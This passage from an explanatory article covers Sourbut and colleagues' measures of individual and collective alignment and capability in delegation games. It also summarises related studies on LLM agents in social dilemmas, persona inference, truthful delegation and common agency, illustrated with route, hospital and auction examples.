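Here σ is the combination of all the agents' policies, and $\sigma_{-i}$ leaves out agent i's. If the other car is on the autobahn, joining it yields 3 and taking the beachfront yields 2. A car that joins it 90% of the time and otherwise takes the beachfront gets 2.9 on average, so its capability is 0.9. The formula does not distinguish between possible causes of the shortfall, such as slow planning, bad maps or random slips.

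### Measuring cooperation

*Collective alignment* asks how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest welfare for all the agents:

$$\mathrm{CA}=1-\sum_i\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\big\lVert\mu-\nu(u_i)\big\rVert,\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_i(u_i-c_i)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The function μ ranks outcomes exactly as welfare does. Agents with stronger preferences, meaning a larger $m_i$, get more weight. The two cars score 0.35 because their preferences agree on avoiding the worst traffic jam but conflict over who should have the autobahn.

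Collective alignment limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. For n agents,

$$w_+-w_\star\le\frac{K\sum_i m_i}{n}\,(1-\mathrm{CA})$$

where K depends on the chosen distance and is 1 for straight-line distance. The limit for the two cars is 2.83, and the actual gap is 6 − 4 = 2. The same formula works for the principals. The two passengers score only 0.63 for collective alignment, yet their ideal and maximal welfare are both 5, because their favorite outcomes happen to coincide.

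The model for the last measure is the *price of anarchy*, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It compares the welfare of the best possible outcome with that of the worst equilibrium. For the cars, the ratio is 4/3. *Collective capability*, CC, measures how much of this loss the agents manage to avoid. It is the number between 0 and 1 for which they achieve a welfare of at least

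$$w_\varepsilon+\mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star-w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ is the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and $w_\varepsilon$ is the lowest welfare possible when every agent secures at least its usual share of attainable utility, $1-\varepsilon_i=\mathrm{IC}_i$. If the cars never make mistakes, both terms are 3. Two cars that always take the autobahn have a collective capability of 0, and two that always split up have a collective capability of 1. If one car always takes the autobahn and the other takes it half the time, average welfare is 3.5 and collective capability is 0.5. The agents might coordinate through communication, binding promises or a social norm.

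A car that gives way gets less than it could, so the formula for individual capability would score its generosity as a lack of capability. To avoid this when estimating the measures, Sourbut and colleagues assume that an observer sees the agents acting alone as well as together.

### Why the measures must vary independently

Sourbut and colleagues require that any combination of the four scores be possible. Otherwise a low score on one measure might only reflect a fault that another already captures, and a developer wouldn't know what to repair.

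They prove that their definitions meet this requirement. Alignment depends on the payoffs, and capability depends on how the agents play, so one can change either capability score without changing the game. One can change individual alignment by altering the principals' utilities while keeping the agents' fixed. One can change collective alignment by altering the agents' utilities, then adjusting the principals' so that each agent's utility stays as far from its principal's as before.

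The requirement also rules out comparing utilities only over outcomes that the agents are likely to reach, although disagreements about other outcomes may never matter. The likely outcomes depend on how capable the agents are, so an agent's alignment score would change as it became more skilled, even if its goal stayed the same.

### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem combines the measures into an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret. Hats mark quantities that use the principals' utilities:

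$$\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)\le\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)+r^*\Big[(w_0-w_\varepsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\Big]+R(\sigma)$$

The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' utility scale into the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios $r_i=\hat m_i/m_i$. The term R corrects for the differences among these ratios, and it disappears if all the ratios are equal or if the agents are perfectly aligned with one another.

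For two cars that never make mistakes and both take the autobahn, the terms are as follows, with $r^*$ set to 0.65.

| Source of loss | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The cars' goals differ from the passengers' | $\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)$ | 3.01 |
| The cars make individual mistakes | $r^*(w_0-w_\varepsilon)$ | 0 |
| The cars fail to cooperate | $r^*(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)$ | 0.65 |
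| The cars' utility scales don't match the passengers' | $R(\sigma)$ | 0.65 |

The total is about 4.3, but the passengers' actual regret is 2.5. Even the worst pair of routes would give them a regret of only 3.5, so in this game the theorem doesn't rule out any pair of routes. The terms are still useful as a list of what can go wrong, but their sizes don't reliably show how much regret each fault causes.

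The last term involves a problem that none of the four measures covers. Suppose two hospitals need the last shipment of a drug, which is worth 50 to the first and 80 to the second. The first hospital's AI has exactly the right preferences but uses units half as large, so it values the shipment at 100. If the two AIs cooperate perfectly to maximize the sum of their own utilities, the shipment goes to the first hospital. The hospitals' average utility is then 25 instead of 40, even though each AI scores 1 on every measure of alignment with its hospital.

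Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of *calibration*. They prove that perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, where no principal could gain without another losing. Maximal welfare also requires the ratios $r_i$ to be equal. Their broader claim that the four conditions are both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes is therefore too strong.

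Calibration also assumes that we can compare people's utilities, and for AI agents a common scale may not make sense. Sourbut and colleagues reply that we can describe any cooperative outcome as the best under some weighting of the agents' utilities. But if we work out the weights from what the agents did, we can't use them to predict whom the agents will favor.

### Perfect control can leave nearly all the regret

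Suppose two hospitals draw on the same scarce stock of antibiotics. Each hospital has an AI that shares the hospital's utility function exactly and never makes a mistake. The table gives one hospital's payoff.

| | Other hospital orders what it needs | Other hospital hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Orders what it needs | 99 | 0 |
| Hoards | 100 | 1 |

Each AI does better by hoarding, whatever the other does. Each hospital therefore ends up with 1 when it could have had 99, a regret of 98 on a scale of 100. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Sourbut and colleagues use to prove that regret can be arbitrarily close to the full scale even when each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal.

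Bringing the agents' preferences closer together may not help either. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two people who lost identical suitcases each claim between $2 and $100. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever made it and minus $2 for the other. Their payments never differ by more than $4, so they have nearly the same preferences over outcomes. But each gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows in such a game, collective alignment approaches 1 while regret approaches its maximum.

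Recent experiments suggest that language models can fall into similar traps. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games and turn them into code. They asked for selfish strategies in some prompts and for strategies that served the group in others. In one game, each player could keep 1 unit or contribute it, and contributions were doubled and split equally among the group. In a group of 64, everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each player gets back only about 0.03 units from their own contribution.

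Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low. The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, which made cooperation harder than it would be for two companies that deal with each other every week. But many assistants that share an online service work under the same conditions. A developer who tested each assistant alone would find that it does what its user asked.

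Market competition can also harm the agents' principals. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that language models acting as sellers undercut one another until prices fell below unit cost. Each low offer helps the buyer who receives it, but sellers can't keep supplying goods at a loss.

Selfish choices don't always reduce welfare this much. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) analyzes employers who can each use the same hiring algorithm or a less accurate private source of advice. The employers may all rationally choose the shared algorithm even when they would be better off as a group with private advice. However, the price of anarchy is at most 2, compared with 99 in the antibiotics game, so the employers always achieve at least half of the best possible welfare.

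### Small errors can compound

A single agent that achieves 95% of the attainable utility loses only 5% of it, but when several agents act, each one's errors can reduce the utility the others can attain.

Suppose two hospital AIs share a stock database. If both keep careful records, each hospital gets 100. If the other AI is careless, the database is nearly useless, and a hospital gets 1 if its own AI keeps careful records, 0.95 if it keeps careless ones and 0 if it keeps none. Careful records are always best, so in the only equilibrium each hospital gets 100. But if both AIs are careless, each hospital gets only 0.95, even though each AI achieves 95% of what it could given the other's behavior. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the error, some game allows a collapse like this.

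Errors do much less harm in the route game. A car that sometimes takes the beachfront by mistake reduces traffic on the autobahn, so its errors can raise average welfare. Errors can lower the average below 3 only if both cars make them more than a fifth of the time. In general, the loss is small if every combination of slightly flawed policies is close to a true equilibrium.

### Random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested how the measures relate to welfare in ordinary games by varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

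The researchers calculated which outcomes were consistent with the chosen capability scores and averaged the principals' welfare over them, without having any agents play these games. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics on typical payoffs but not whether the scores would predict what real AI agents do.

They repeated the experiment with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures held at values from 0 to 1. Welfare still depended on each measure in broadly the same way, but the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. Real interactions usually have far more than 1,000 outcomes, so we could probably learn little about them from the limits.

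Another test estimated the measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs in 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can compare two utility functions on whatever outcomes occur, but judging capability requires knowing how much better or worse the agents could have done.

Sourbut and colleagues can give only upper limits on capability, and they need all utilities to be nonnegative. Their limit for collective capability is the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest. Even if the two cars had no collective capability, an observer who saw welfare values of 3 and 4 could conclude only that their collective capability was at most 0.75.

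Alignment is easy to estimate here only because the observer sees the payoffs of both the principals and the agents. If the observer saw only the agents' behavior, many different goals would fit that behavior equally well.

### Hidden preferences and dishonest principals

In *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace known utilities with a list of possible *personas*. A coordinating program assigns tasks to agents, and each agent's hidden persona determines how it responds. After every round, the program updates the probability of each persona. Its regret is the total welfare the group loses compared with the best assignments for the true personas.

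Keeping separate probabilities for each agent makes this practical. With 20 agents and four personas, the program stores 80 numbers instead of one for each of about 1.1 trillion combinations. Shi and colleagues prove that this loses no information if three conditions hold: the personas are initially independent, the environment doesn't depend on them, and each agent's responses depend only on its own persona. Cumulative regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

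In a game with three agents and 20 rounds, a version of the program that favors informative assignments had the lowest regret except for a program that was given the personas. This was true with all four language models tested. In open-ended conversation, the program still updated its beliefs, but the results didn't improve. The method also needs a list that contains each agent's true persona, and real users may want something that isn't on it.

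Principals may also have a reason to mislead their own agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives the example of an advertiser whose software bids whatever value the advertiser reports. Suppose an ad slot is worth 200 to the advertiser, the highest bidder pays their own bid, and the only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 300. If the advertiser honestly reports 200, it makes no profit, because it pays 200 whenever it wins. If it reports 100, it wins a third of the time and makes 100 each time, for an average profit of about 33.

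Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting is exactly the agent's regret over the actions that some report could make it take:

$$\max_t U(\pi(t))-U(\pi(\theta))=\max_{a\in\pi(\Theta)}U(a)-U(\pi(\theta))$$

Here θ is the principal's true preference, π(t) is what the agent does after a report t, π(Θ) is the set of actions it can be led to take, and U is the principal's true expected utility. The identity follows almost directly from the definitions, because the report is the principal's only way to influence the agent. It is still useful in practice, because a principal's gain from exaggerating is evidence that the agent doesn't act as well as it could on honest instructions. But a principal who can't gain by exaggerating may still have a useless agent, such as software that bids zero whatever the report.

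### One agent for several principals

In a delegation game, each principal has its own agent, but the pharmacy AI serves both a finance office and a ward of nurses. Economists call sharing one agent in this way *common agency*, after a 1986 paper by Bernheim and Whinston. We can still calculate a separate regret for each principal.

| Ordering policy | Value to finance | Value to nurses | Regret of finance | Regret of nurses |
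|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compromise | 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Most generous | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The compromise has the highest average value, 65, which is 35 below the ideal welfare of 100. This difference is also the average of the two regrets. An AI that has to choose one of these policies cannot bring the average regret below 35, however well aligned it is, because the conflict is between the principals.

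*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies common agency to a language model that must balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It treats each objective as a principal that offers the model incentives for particular words. Words with higher total incentives become more likely, but the model stays close to its original behavior. Each principal's utility is what it gains from the model's choices minus the incentives it provides.

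They define a regret for every principal j after T rounds:

$$R_j(T)=\max_{\bar y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_j\big(\bar y;\,Y_{-j}^{(t)}\big)-f_j\big(y_j^{(t)};\,Y_{-j}^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_j^{(t)}$ is the incentive principal j offered in round t, $Y_{-j}^{(t)}$ is the total the others offered, and $f_j$ is j's utility. The average regret approaches zero if the incentives converge to an equilibrium. However, this regret only measures how well a principal chose its incentives, given what the others offered. If the finance office can offer far larger incentives than the nurses, the nurses' regret may be zero even though the resulting policy is worth almost nothing to them.

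A human professional can sometimes handle such conflicts by getting the consent of everyone involved. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that this is hardly possible for a popular AI system with thousands or millions of users. The same company may also run the agents on both sides of a negotiation, in which case a better deal for one customer is a worse deal for the other.

Sometimes the person at risk isn't the agent's principal. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) defines *altruistic regret*, which measures how much an AI's partner loses relative to the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In the route game with faithful cars, the only equilibrium gives each passenger 3, so two cars on the autobahn have an altruistic regret of zero, even though the passengers could average 4 each if the cars took turns.
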